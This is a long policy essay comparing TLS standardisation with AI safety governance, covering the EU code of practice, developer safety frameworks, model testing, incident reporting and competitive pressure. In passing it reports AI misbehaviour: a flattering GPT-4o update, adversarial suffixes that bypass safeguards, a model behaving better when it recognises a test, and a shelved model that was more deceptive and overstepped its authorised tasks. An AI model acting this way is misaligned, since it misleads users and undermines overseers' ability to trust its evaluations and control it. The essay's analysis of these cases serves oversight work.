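The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. As of October 2026, it was instead pointing developers to the July 2025 code of practice. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

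The safety and security chapter mostly governs how developers manage risk. Under its eighth commitment, for example, a developer must decide who oversees severe risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

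Even these duties can be hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the code, deals only with this one commitment. It focuses on how to divide the responsibilities because developers most need clarification there, and it gives them a detailed checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries.

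The chapter comes closer to setting a measurable level when it asks developers to define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and to explain which risks they consider acceptable. But developers choose the tiers themselves, so two companies could both comply while accepting different amounts of risk.

AI developers began by writing their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks.

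A company's safety framework typically describes a dangerous capability, how the company will test for it, and the safeguards a model needs if it has that capability. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

That case is evidence that a framework can affect a release even when the measurements are inconclusive. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and can revise the framework, which is more control than any single company has over TLS.

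### Who tests AI models?

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests some of the most advanced models before release. Its staff look for capabilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and try to get around the models' safeguards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to provide access to their models before and after release.

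These arrangements are mainly voluntary. The British institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. The developer largely decides how much access and time the testers get. A government institute can still find problems that a company missed, and its staff don't depend on the company for their salaries.

Developers also invite private organisations to run tests. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, while Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its developers. The EU code generally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions that include when a developer cannot find a qualified one. Because developers can choose whom to invite, evaluators may worry about losing access if they are too critical.

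Auditors mostly examine companies rather than models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limits as the audits DigiNotar passed before its break-in. AI also has no public record comparable to Certificate Transparency.

Even after December 2027, the EU AI Act will let most developers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The authorities can ask for their compliance documents later.

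### Why a passed test is weak evidence

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. But within days, people were posting conversations in which the model flattered them excessively and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

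OpenAI wrote in its published account of the episode that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The tests that governed the release were accurate about what they measured, but none measured flattery, the behaviour that turned out to matter. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns.

Adding a test for flattery helps with that problem, but even a well-chosen test gives limited evidence about rare failures. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, a tester who tries *n* conversations, fairly sampled from real use, has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no failures. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so seeing none is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

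Even if a model completes 10,000 conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. If people had 100 million conversations with the model every day, up to 30,000 of them could go wrong. These numbers are illustrative, but the most widely used chatbots operate on at least that scale.

Real tests are also not a fair sample of the inputs a model will receive, because some users try to make it fail. Wallin and Reddie cite "adversarial suffixes", strings of text that often look like gibberish but can make a language model bypass its safeguards. A tester who tries only ordinary requests would not find them.

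A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A good test score can therefore overstate how well a model will behave with real users.

Tests are still worth running because a failure is strong evidence of a problem, and a company can fix many problems before release. But the company also needs to monitor a system that passes, because real use can reveal problems the tests missed. Running TLS 1.3 on real networks, for example, revealed faulty middleboxes that no proof had covered.

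### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are one way to learn what tests missed. Developers who sign the EU code agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission has drafted guidance on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, and consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

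The European Commission has started to follow up on AI safety incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents. The same month, its AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work and on recent incidents.

AI still lacks a shared international system for reporting incidents. Wallin and Reddie suggest learning from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose emergency network lets more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries exchange urgent notices and ask for help. The agency also keeps a database of lost, stolen and illegally traded nuclear material, which governments can search for patterns. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports, so they tend to miss failures that only the developer has noticed.

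Wider reporting would be particularly useful because AI systems often share weaknesses. An attack that works on one company's model may work on another's, and an early warning could let the second company fix the problem before attackers exploit it. Developers may hesitate to publish details before a fix exists, so a reporting system also needs a way to share them confidentially.

### Checking computing under an international agreement

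If governments agreed to limit or supervise the training of very powerful models, each would want to know whether the others were complying. Many proposals for checking this focus on computing hardware, because training such a model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or software.

In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed one way for an inspector to check whether a training run had followed the rules without watching it continuously. Chips in data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough records to prove to the inspector how it had produced that model, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of chips.

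No international agreement yet requires checks of this kind. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission relies mainly on developers to report when they cross that threshold.

Wallin and Reddie describe three arms control precedents for such checks. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and required the two sides to exchange technical data. The parties added on-site inspections and seismic monitoring in 1990, 16 years later, to help the United States ratify it. The INF Treaty on ground-launched missiles combined inspections with data exchanges every six months, and the parties to New START also exchanged data twice a year.

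The 1974 treaty suggests that agreeing on a limit can be much faster than agreeing on how to check it. But it is only one case, and Cold War politics probably caused much of the delay. Distant instruments can also detect the ground shaking from a nuclear test, whereas an outsider may find it hard to tell what a data centre is computing.

Wallin and Reddie have doubts about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and would prefer an organisation with universal membership that does not divide countries into haves and have-nots from the start. They also think rivals can cooperate on safety testing without revealing much about how to build better systems, since AI companies already publish safety research while keeping their model designs and training data secret. Being able to share safety work this way would help with common test methods, but inspectors of a training run would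 probably need to see more sensitive information.

### RAND's four elements

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines seven US programmes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The report identifies four elements that such a programme needs, and finds that programmes with one or more weak elements had lower compliance and more frequent security gaps.

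| Element | What it involves | Present practice for the most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | Authority, money and expertise to run the programme | The EU's AI Office has legal authority; the UK and US institutes have expertise but rely mainly on voluntary access |
| Security requirements | Clear expectations for protecting systems, data and buildings | The EU code and developers' own frameworks, with no common measurable level |
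| Compliance verification | Audits, inspections and required reports | Developers' reports, outside tests and some incident reporting; no routine inspections |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or loss of benefits such as a licence | The EU can impose fines; US practice depends largely on state laws and companies' promises |

The study is about protecting AI developers from theft, sabotage and misuse, which is only part of AI safety. Its four elements are general enough to be useful for the rest, though a company can check whether a door is locked more easily than how a model will behave.

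Verification currently seems to be the weakest of the four. Enforcement has become stronger in Europe, where the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The 2026 regulation also gives the AI Office powers to investigate certain systems built on those models, including by inspecting premises. But a regulator can only punish violations it finds, and the same regulation calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent specialist staff, which suggests that legislators were concerned about its capacity.

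Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of organising oversight in the United States. They rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also consider them the heaviest burden on industry. These standards would involve inspections, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break into developers' systems. Self-regulation with government help rates lowest for security and compliance but places little burden on companies. An approval scheme for companies that sell to the government and an industry-run certificate fall in between. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried all four approaches on AI developers.

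The study does not recommend one approach for every case. Policymakers who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may find strict, government-led standards justified, while lighter arrangements may be enough for those who think the risks are more modest. US practice is still closest to self-regulation with government help. The strictest option would draw on NIST security standards for AI developers, which the study lists with the qualification "if developed".

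### Milestones reached by December 2026

The table leaves out deprecation and the disappearance of old versions because most AI standards are too new to have predecessors that need retiring.

| Item | What it governs or checks | Milestone reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Management | Published, voluntary | January 2023 |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Management, plus thresholds each developer sets | Published by several leading developers | From September 2023 |
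| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Published; auditors certify companies | December 2023 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Management, plus risk tiers each developer sets | Published; several leading developers signed | July 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Management | Harmonised standard in effect | October 2026 |
| Other EU standards for high-risk AI | Mostly technical requirements | In development | First due April 2025 |
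| EU standards for general-purpose models | Not yet decided | Not requested | As of October 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Management and general technical requirements | Adopted, application postponed | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK government testing | Models' capabilities and safeguards | In operation, voluntary | Since November 2023 |
| Outside evaluators | Models' capabilities and behaviour | In operation; EU code requires them, with exceptions | Code published July 2025 |
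| EU guidance on serious incidents | Harm from high-risk systems | Draft; consultation closed | November 2025 |
| International checks on computing | Large training runs | Proposed only | Shavit's scheme: 2023 |

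## What does competition do to standard-setting?

AI developers are writing safety rules for themselves while they compete for customers, and governments are writing AI laws while they compete for investment. TLS also developed among rival companies, whose competition got the first versions out quickly and later made the protocol faster. But competition also discouraged each browser maker from dropping old versions until four of them agreed to do it together.

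### Netscape against Microsoft

In late 1994 Netscape's browser was spreading fast, but web traffic was unencrypted, which held back online shopping. According to *The Legend of Kipp Hickman* (Ristić, 2025), Netscape gave the problem to an engineer, Kipp Hickman, who three months later had a design and working code for SSL 2.0. The company included the protocol in its browser from March 1995.

Hickman mainly wanted to stop people from listening in on traffic. Of checking the server's identity, Hickman said years later, "We just threw that in at the end." That check relies on certificates, and Chrome did not require a public record of every new certificate until 2018. Still, Ristić admires the decision to take on a small project that could succeed when others at the time wanted end-to-end encryption, which was far more ambitious.

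Haste also influenced where Netscape put the encryption. Columbia University's lecture slides, *TLS*, describe building it into the browser and the server as architecturally "the worst solution", with the one advantage that it was doable. Netscape controlled both programs, so it did not need agreements with banks or operating system makers.

Microsoft responded with a rival protocol, PCT, which worked only in its own browser and server software. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The SSL 3.0 Protocol*, PCT fixed some of SSL 2.0's shortcomings, and SSL 3.0 incorporated PCT's advances. Netscape did not want Microsoft to take over the standard, and it released SSL 3.0 21 months after SSL 2.0, a shorter gap than the one before any later version.

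By then the web was in danger of splitting between two protocols. A company that wrote software for Netscape brought the two sides together, and both agreed to support the IETF taking over the work. Some participants doubted that the starting point, SSL 3.0, had been designed openly. In May 1996, Yee (1996) objected on the working group's mailing list that Netscape had chosen its features almost alone. The IETF made some changes and renamed the protocol TLS, partly to avoid appearing to rubber-stamp one company's product.

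After TLS 1.0, the protocol had no serious competitor, and the next version took more than seven years. This fits the idea that competition speeds up standard-setting, although SSL 2.0 also had more urgent flaws to fix than TLS 1.0 did.

### Google's QUIC and the pressure for speed

Another rival to TLS appeared in 2013, when two Google engineers designed QUIC Crypto, the security layer of Google's QUIC protocol. With TLS 1.2, a new visitor's browser had to wait for two round trips to the server before it could request a page. At a tenth of a second per round trip, the handshake added a fifth of a second. QUIC Crypto let a returning browser send its request immediately.

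Google could use QUIC between its own browser and websites without anyone's permission, so the IETF risked losing some of the web's busiest traffic to a protocol it had not designed. According to van der Merwe, QUIC put pressure on the TLS working group to shorten the handshake. TLS 1.3 cut the handshake delay to one round trip for new visitors and could eliminate it for returning visitors.

The second improvement matched QUIC's speed, but to achieve it the working group accepted that an attacker could replay early data. In 2021 the IETF published its own version of QUIC, which uses the TLS 1.3 handshake instead of Google's. As in the 1990s, the rivalry ended with a common standard that contained ideas from both sides.

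### Why no browser maker wanted to go first

Competition discouraged browser makers from removing old protocol versions, because a company that dropped one risked losing users to its rivals. *The end of TLS 1.0 and 1.1* (Böck, 2018) cites the fear of losing users as a reason earlier plans to drop old protocols met resistance.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose browsers A and B have 100 million users each, and if only one browser dropped TLS 1.0, 1 million of its users would leave. Dropping it would also spare each maker some maintenance and security trouble, a benefit the maker values as much as 300,000 users. The middle column below gives A's gain or loss, measured in users.

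| Decision | A's result if 1 million would switch | A's result if 100,000 would switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep TLS 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A drops it | −700,000 | +200,000 |
| Only B drops it | +1,000,000 | +100,000 |
| Both drop it | +300,000 | +300,000 |

If 1 million people would switch, maker A does better by keeping TLS 1.0 whatever maker B does. B faces the same choice, so both keep it, even though both would gain if they dropped it together. A private promise to drop it might not solve this, because each maker would gain even more by breaking the promise.

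A public announcement can change these numbers. The owner of an outdated site might ignore a warning from one browser maker, but would lose nearly all visitors if every major browser refused to connect. Suppose the announcement leads nine in ten of these owners to upgrade, so that only 100,000 people would switch browsers. A then does better by dropping TLS 1.0 whatever B does (last column). In this example, this holds whenever fewer than 300,000 people would switch.

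### The joint withdrawal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1

In October 2018 Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. *Modernizing Transport Security* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that the two versions then accounted for 0.5% of encrypted connections from Chrome. Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) acknowledges that the company knew of no specific problem with TLS 1.0 that required immediate action. So, unlike many of the industry's earlier changes, this one was not a response to a new attack.

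*Intent to Deprecate* (Benjamin, 2018) began a discussion of the plan among the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Rick Byers wrote that they normally avoided "hopeful deprecations", in which they announce a removal and hope that use will fall in time. Several such attempts to remove old web features had failed. Byers supported an exception because the industry was moving together and giving long notice.

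Adam Langley, one of the designers of QUIC Crypto, gave another reason for optimism. A site's TLS version depends on its server software, and only a few kinds are common, while outdated web code is scattered across many pages. Daniel Bratell of Opera thought another year's notice might not be enough, because servers without TLS 1.2 had probably gone 5 to 10 years without a proper upgrade.

Bratell's doubts were partly justified. Shortly before the deadline, Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* reported that major banks, governments and telecoms companies were among those still using TLS 1.0. Thompson's *Intent to Remove* (2020) describes how Chrome had increased the pressure in stages, first with a warning that only web developers would see, then with a "Not Secure" label, and finally with a full-page warning.

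Sophos' *COVID-19 forces browser makers to continue supporting TLS 1.0* reports that when the pandemic began, Mozilla restored support for old versions of TLS so that people could reach government sites with information about the virus. Firefox and Chrome dropped those versions that summer, a few months late.

The four companies had little to lose when they succeeded, because TLS 1.2 was already ten years old and most sites supported it. Five years earlier, Microsoft had kept RC4 as a fallback when refusing it would have cut off almost 4% of the sites in its study. The joint announcement is good evidence that rivals can finish retiring an old standard together, but it doesn't show that they would do so when it would still cut off many sites.

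### How an AI race could weaken standards

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how much safety work to do before a release. If one company spends two extra months testing a model, it may lose customers to a competitor that does not. None would fall behind if they all spent the two months. Companies under this pressure may also argue for weaker standards, or for vague ones that they can meet without changing their plans.

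Some developers have written rules that let them change their safeguards in response to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate.

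This reasoning makes sense for one company, because staying behind may not make the world much safer if a reckless competitor has already released a similar model. But if every company adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The companies also decide for themselves whether a competitor's release justifies the change. Having to announce the change publicly restrains them somewhat, since customers, staff and regulators can object.

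A joint commitment like the browser makers' would address this, but it would be harder for AI developers to arrange. If they agree to delay their products, competition authorities may treat this as an agreement to restrict supply. Dropping a ten-year-old option from a free browser was much less likely to raise that concern.

Two departures in autumn 2026 added to the worry that AI companies are moving too fast. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and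 that it slows down when necessary.

The resignations of Coxon and Robinson are stronger evidence that some safety staff had lost confidence in their employers than that competition was the cause. Both had worked inside their companies, so their warnings deserve weight. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and poor management could produce the same complaints without competition.

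Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) that more employees should quit. Departures could put pressure on companies that need scarce researchers, but they could also leave fewer people inside to argue for delaying a release.

### Competitiveness and the EU's delay

Governments can also hesitate to go first. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because standards were missing and partly out of fear that strict rules would put European companies at a disadvantage. Raposo observes that supporters of the delay spoke of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which echoed a report on the European economy by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister.

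The competitiveness argument is strongest for small companies, which have fewer people to handle compliance and may not survive a long wait for clear rules. But a delay does not make the rules cheaper to follow once they apply. Raposo thinks the AI Act regulates too much and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, yet regards the postponement as a missed opportunity to fix the law. The EU would have had trouble keeping to the original dates even without foreign competition, because the standards were unfinished.

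### Mueller and Yoo's case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, are more hopeful about competition. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, they compare ordinary regulation with voluntary standards that private bodies develop through open processes. They claim only that such standards are better than the realistic alternatives, not that they are ideal.

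The first argument is that voluntary standards have to prove their worth. Many people expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, for example, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. A regulator who had chosen Bluetooth early might have locked everyone into the weaker option. Standards bodies also compete. In the 1990s the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the IETF and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

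Mueller and Yoo also think private bodies have more expertise than governments, adapt faster and work more easily across borders. Governments struggle to hire specialists when companies pay some new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. The EU's legislators spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a specific use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

Mueller and Yoo accept that competition between standards bodies could cause a race to the bottom, in which companies take their work to whichever body will write the weakest standard. Companies have a reason to adopt a standard that makes products work together, but one that reduces discrimination may bring costs without immediate profit. Mueller and Yoo expect three pressures to counteract the race.

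- Companies may adopt strict standards voluntarily to avoid stricter laws.
- Existing law already applies to AI. A company whose careless use of AI injures someone can face a negligence claim, and following a recognised standard may help it show that it acted reasonably.
- A company that abandons an inclusive standards body for a lenient one may damage its reputation.

The threat of new laws works only if companies believe it. Mueller and Yoo present growing hostility to US regulatory agencies as a reason to prefer a system that needs less government. But that hostility also makes the government less likely to step in when private standards fail, and the EU's postponement also makes the threat less believable. Liability has a different weakness, because courts act after the harm and victims may struggle to prove what caused it.

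Other security standards also support only part of their case, because voluntary standards such as DNSSEC stalled when early adopters gained little. AI standards that mainly protect people other than the customer may stall for the same reason.

Mueller and Yoo warn that large companies may shape a standard to raise smaller competitors' costs, and that countries may treat standards bodies as another place to compete. They cite a Wall Street Journal report about an election at 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards. A candidate from Huawei was running, and representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to record proof that they had voted for that candidate.

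They also criticise ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission for making most people participate through national bodies and for charging 199 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001. Their remedies include financial support for civil society groups and rules that require agreement within each group of participants, so that companies cannot prevail by outnumbering everyone else.

### OpenAI shelves a model

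A recent decision by OpenAI somewhat supports the idea that companies will accept a commercial cost to meet a safety standard. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

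OpenAI gave up a planned release in a crowded market, and it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety.

But this was a fairly easy case. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so the company also had commercial reasons to hold it back. OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which kept the gap short. A harder test would be a model that customers like but that could help a few people cause serious harm to others. A company that delayed such a model would lose sales, while most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers.

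### The Manchester Compact

Governments could try to solve their own first-mover problem by acting together. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

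The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. If both countries adopted the same duties at the same time, neither would have to fear falling behind by going first. However, the G20 has 21 members that usually decide by consensus, whereas only four browser makers had to agree. The compact also has no measurable requirements yet, while the browser makers named the two versions they would drop and the year.

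Waiting for every country to agree also carries a risk. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. This would spare British companies from rules their competitors don't face, but if the talks stall, the bill may stall too.

### Who could do what the browser makers did?

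Four companies could retire TLS 1.0 for most of the web because they made the browsers nearly everyone used. Smaller browser makers were not involved, but many would get the change anyway because they built on Chromium. No group has that much control over AI, though several have some control.

Cloud providers may be the closest match. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI developers and sell access to their models, so they could refuse to host a model that had not passed an independent test. But they aren't independent themselves, because Google develops its own models, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They also can't stop a developer from using its own data centre, or a user from running a downloaded model at home.

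Large buyers, such as banks and hospitals, can require a standard in their contracts. But few have the expertise to test an advanced model, and they have little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. They would also have to agree on what to ask for. Even the US government was too small a customer to make it worthwhile for companies to build highly secure computers under the Orange Book.

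Insurers can charge careful companies lower premiums, so a distant risk would affect what a company pays each year. But insurers need a long record of claims to set those premiums, and AI does not have one yet. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and a catastrophe could cause losses larger than any insurer could pay. An insurer that finds the risk too uncertain can protect itself by excluding AI from its policies, but that does nothing to improve the model.

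Governments can bind every company that sells in their territory, including those that would ignore a buyer or an insurer. But a regulator has to discover and prove a violation, whereas a browser automatically refuses connections that use an outdated protocol. Governments also compete with one another for AI companies, as the debate over the EU's delay shows.

These groups could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. For example, a government could require an independent test, and cloud providers could refuse to host models without a valid result, much as Chrome refuses certificates without log receipts. The rule would apply to all the providers at once, so none would lose customers by being the first to refuse.

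## Where does the comparison between TLS and AI fail?

TLS is a set of rules for exchanging messages, while an advanced AI model answers questions, writes software and sometimes acts without supervision. Most differences between them suggest that AI standards will take longer to mature, or that waiting for them will be more dangerous. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a new rule could spread quickly. AI may also speed up the development of standards, and evidence from 2026 gives some idea of which steps.

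### Researchers can define what makes TLS secure

The researchers who analysed TLS 1.3 could state exactly what they were trying to prove. To define the secrecy of a key, cryptographers imagine a game in which the attacker controls the network and watches a handshake. An analyst then tosses a coin and gives the attacker either the real key or a random string of the same length, and the attacker guesses which it is. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the measure of success is the attacker's advantage:

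advantage = | Pr(correct guess) − ½ |

The key counts as secret if the advantage is negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

AI safety has no agreed definition equivalent to the security definitions used to analyse TLS 1.3. A standard could require that a model never help anyone cause serious harm, but the same explanation of how a disease spreads might help a nurse or an attacker. Even with a good definition, a proof that a model met it would have to cover every possible input to a system whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. These problems delay the point at which an AI safety standard could withstand analysis as TLS 1.3 has, and some standards may never reach it.

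Like AI, TLS began without suitable security proofs. Researchers did not publish a security model designed for its overlapping use of keys until 2012, 17 years after SSL 2.0. But cryptographers had a formal definition of secure key exchange by 1993 and spent the following years adapting it to real protocols. AI researchers have no comparable definition of safe behaviour for a model to start from.

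AI developers already have the mathematics for some of the checking. For example, a developer can use the mathematics behind public certificate logs to prove that nobody has altered a log of its training runs. Tools for checking records could therefore mature much sooner than guarantees about what a model will do.

### Some AI harms may be permanent

The designers of TLS 1.3 knew what to remove largely because of attacks on earlier versions. After each attack, operators could repair their servers and the web kept working. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, a better standard the following year would not undo the deaths. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

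Suppose a field learns mainly from serious failures, and each failure has a 10% chance of causing permanent, large-scale harm. After five failures, the chance that at least one has caused such harm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows why learning from failures, which was tolerable for TLS, might not be for AI.

For the most severe risks, a standard has to work before the first major failure. Developing such a standard probably takes longer than writing a first attempt and correcting it later. TLS 1.3 is a better precedent than the earlier versions because researchers analysed it before release.

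Some security failures also do permanent harm, and many AI failures are easy to reverse. After the DigiNotar break-in, someone intercepted the email of people in Iran, and nobody could restore their privacy. By contrast, OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering three days after releasing it. Developers can learn from failures like that one much as the TLS working group did.

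### AI developers don't need a shared standard

A browser and a server that have no TLS version in common can't connect. This gave Netscape and Microsoft a strong reason to settle on one protocol in the 1990s, before any law required it. Two AI developers can follow different safety rules, or none, and their products will still work. Most developers will therefore probably adopt a safety standard only under pressure from laws, large buyers or the public, which tends to be slower and less reliable than the need to connect.

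Browsers and servers needed a common version of TLS to connect, but it didn't have to be a safe one. Old versions lasted so long mainly because operators did not want to turn away visitors who still relied on them. AI developers don't need a common safety test to connect with anyone, and adopting a stricter one doesn't cut them off. AI standards may therefore take longer than TLS did to reach majority use, but old ones could be easier to retire.

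### Models change faster than standards

AI models change faster than TLS did. TLS 1.2 was the newest version for ten years, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released its successor in November. The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act took three years and five months from request to legal effect. A developer that released a major model every six months would release almost seven in that time.

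A developer that retrains a model has to test it again, so test results also go out of date, as the proofs about drafts of TLS 1.3 did. This makes it harder for AI standards to withstand analysis, because the evidence may describe a model that few people still use.

Standards bodies can partly avoid the problem by standardising how developers test AI models or manage risk, instead of the properties of a particular model. Cremers and colleagues similarly reused their formal model of one TLS 1.3 draft to analyse a later one. But rules about risk management, which last longest, also reveal the least about how an AI model behaves.

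One advantage of rapid replacement is that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone on the same day, whereas some phones will use TLS 1.0 until their owners throw them away. The old AI systems that stay in use longest will probably be mostly downloaded models and systems built into other products.

### A few companies could move quickly

The best reason to expect AI standards to spread faster than TLS did is that a handful of companies lead AI development. A single hosting company, Squarespace, brought TLS 1.3 to most of its customers' websites in about a month. If the leading AI developers adopted a common test, it would cover most use of the most advanced models almost immediately.

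But the changes that spread this way were nearly free for the companies that made them, and TLS 1.3 even made websites faster. An AI developer can lose customers if a safety test delays a release, which creates the same first-mover problem that browser makers faced with old versions. Concentration helps a decision take effect sooner, but it may not lead companies to make that decision any sooner.

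### Are web standards relevant to alignment?

People interested in AI safety have debated online whether the web's history is relevant to alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). One participant, who works on standards, argued that common standards let different browsers open the same pages, while phone software split between two companies' systems. The participant also argued that standards bodies have handled some of the hardest problems of technical coordination, and that leading AI developers will want to take part because the public will be watching.

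A critic replied that web protocols are a poor model for controlling very powerful AI, because they had many security flaws and their designers often made mistakes and patched them later. The defender answered that perfect security is unrealistic in any field and that AI would still be safer with standards than without them. The critic accepted that standards could help with security but expected them to distract from alignment.

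Others in the discussion worried that standards could slow the most careful developers while the least careful ignored them. Someone who had studied AI standards thought standards were good at spreading existing best practices but rarely influenced the leading companies. A more hopeful participant didn't expect standards to solve alignment either, but thought they could steer research, restrict what AI agents may do on the internet and give governments a basis for monitoring one another.

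The critic's description of the web is accurate for every version up to TLS 1.2, and less so for TLS 1.3. The stronger objection is that alignment researchers have no technique as well understood as those behind SSL. Researchers published SSL's key exchange and encryption methods in the 1970s, almost 20 years before Netscape used them, so Netscape's engineer could build the protocol from known methods. A standards body can require AI developers to test for deception, but it can't require them to fix it reliably until someone has found a way to do so.

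### Which steps has AI sped up?

AI can now find some flaws within days, but the steps that follow still take months or years, as recent cases show.

| Step | Recent case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Weakness in a proposed signature method | About 60 hours |
| Agreeing on a repair | A PHP flaw first found in 2024 | About two years |
| Preparing and releasing the repair | The same flaw | 10 weeks |
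| Replacing old technology | US government's move to post-quantum cryptography | About six years from NIST's first standards, if agencies meet the 2030 deadline |

HAWK is a signature method that NIST was evaluating as a defence against future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers significantly weakened it using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. In the same project, they improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption algorithm. Neither result affected systems in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* gives the figure of 60 hours and suggests that such models could expose weak designs before they become standards.

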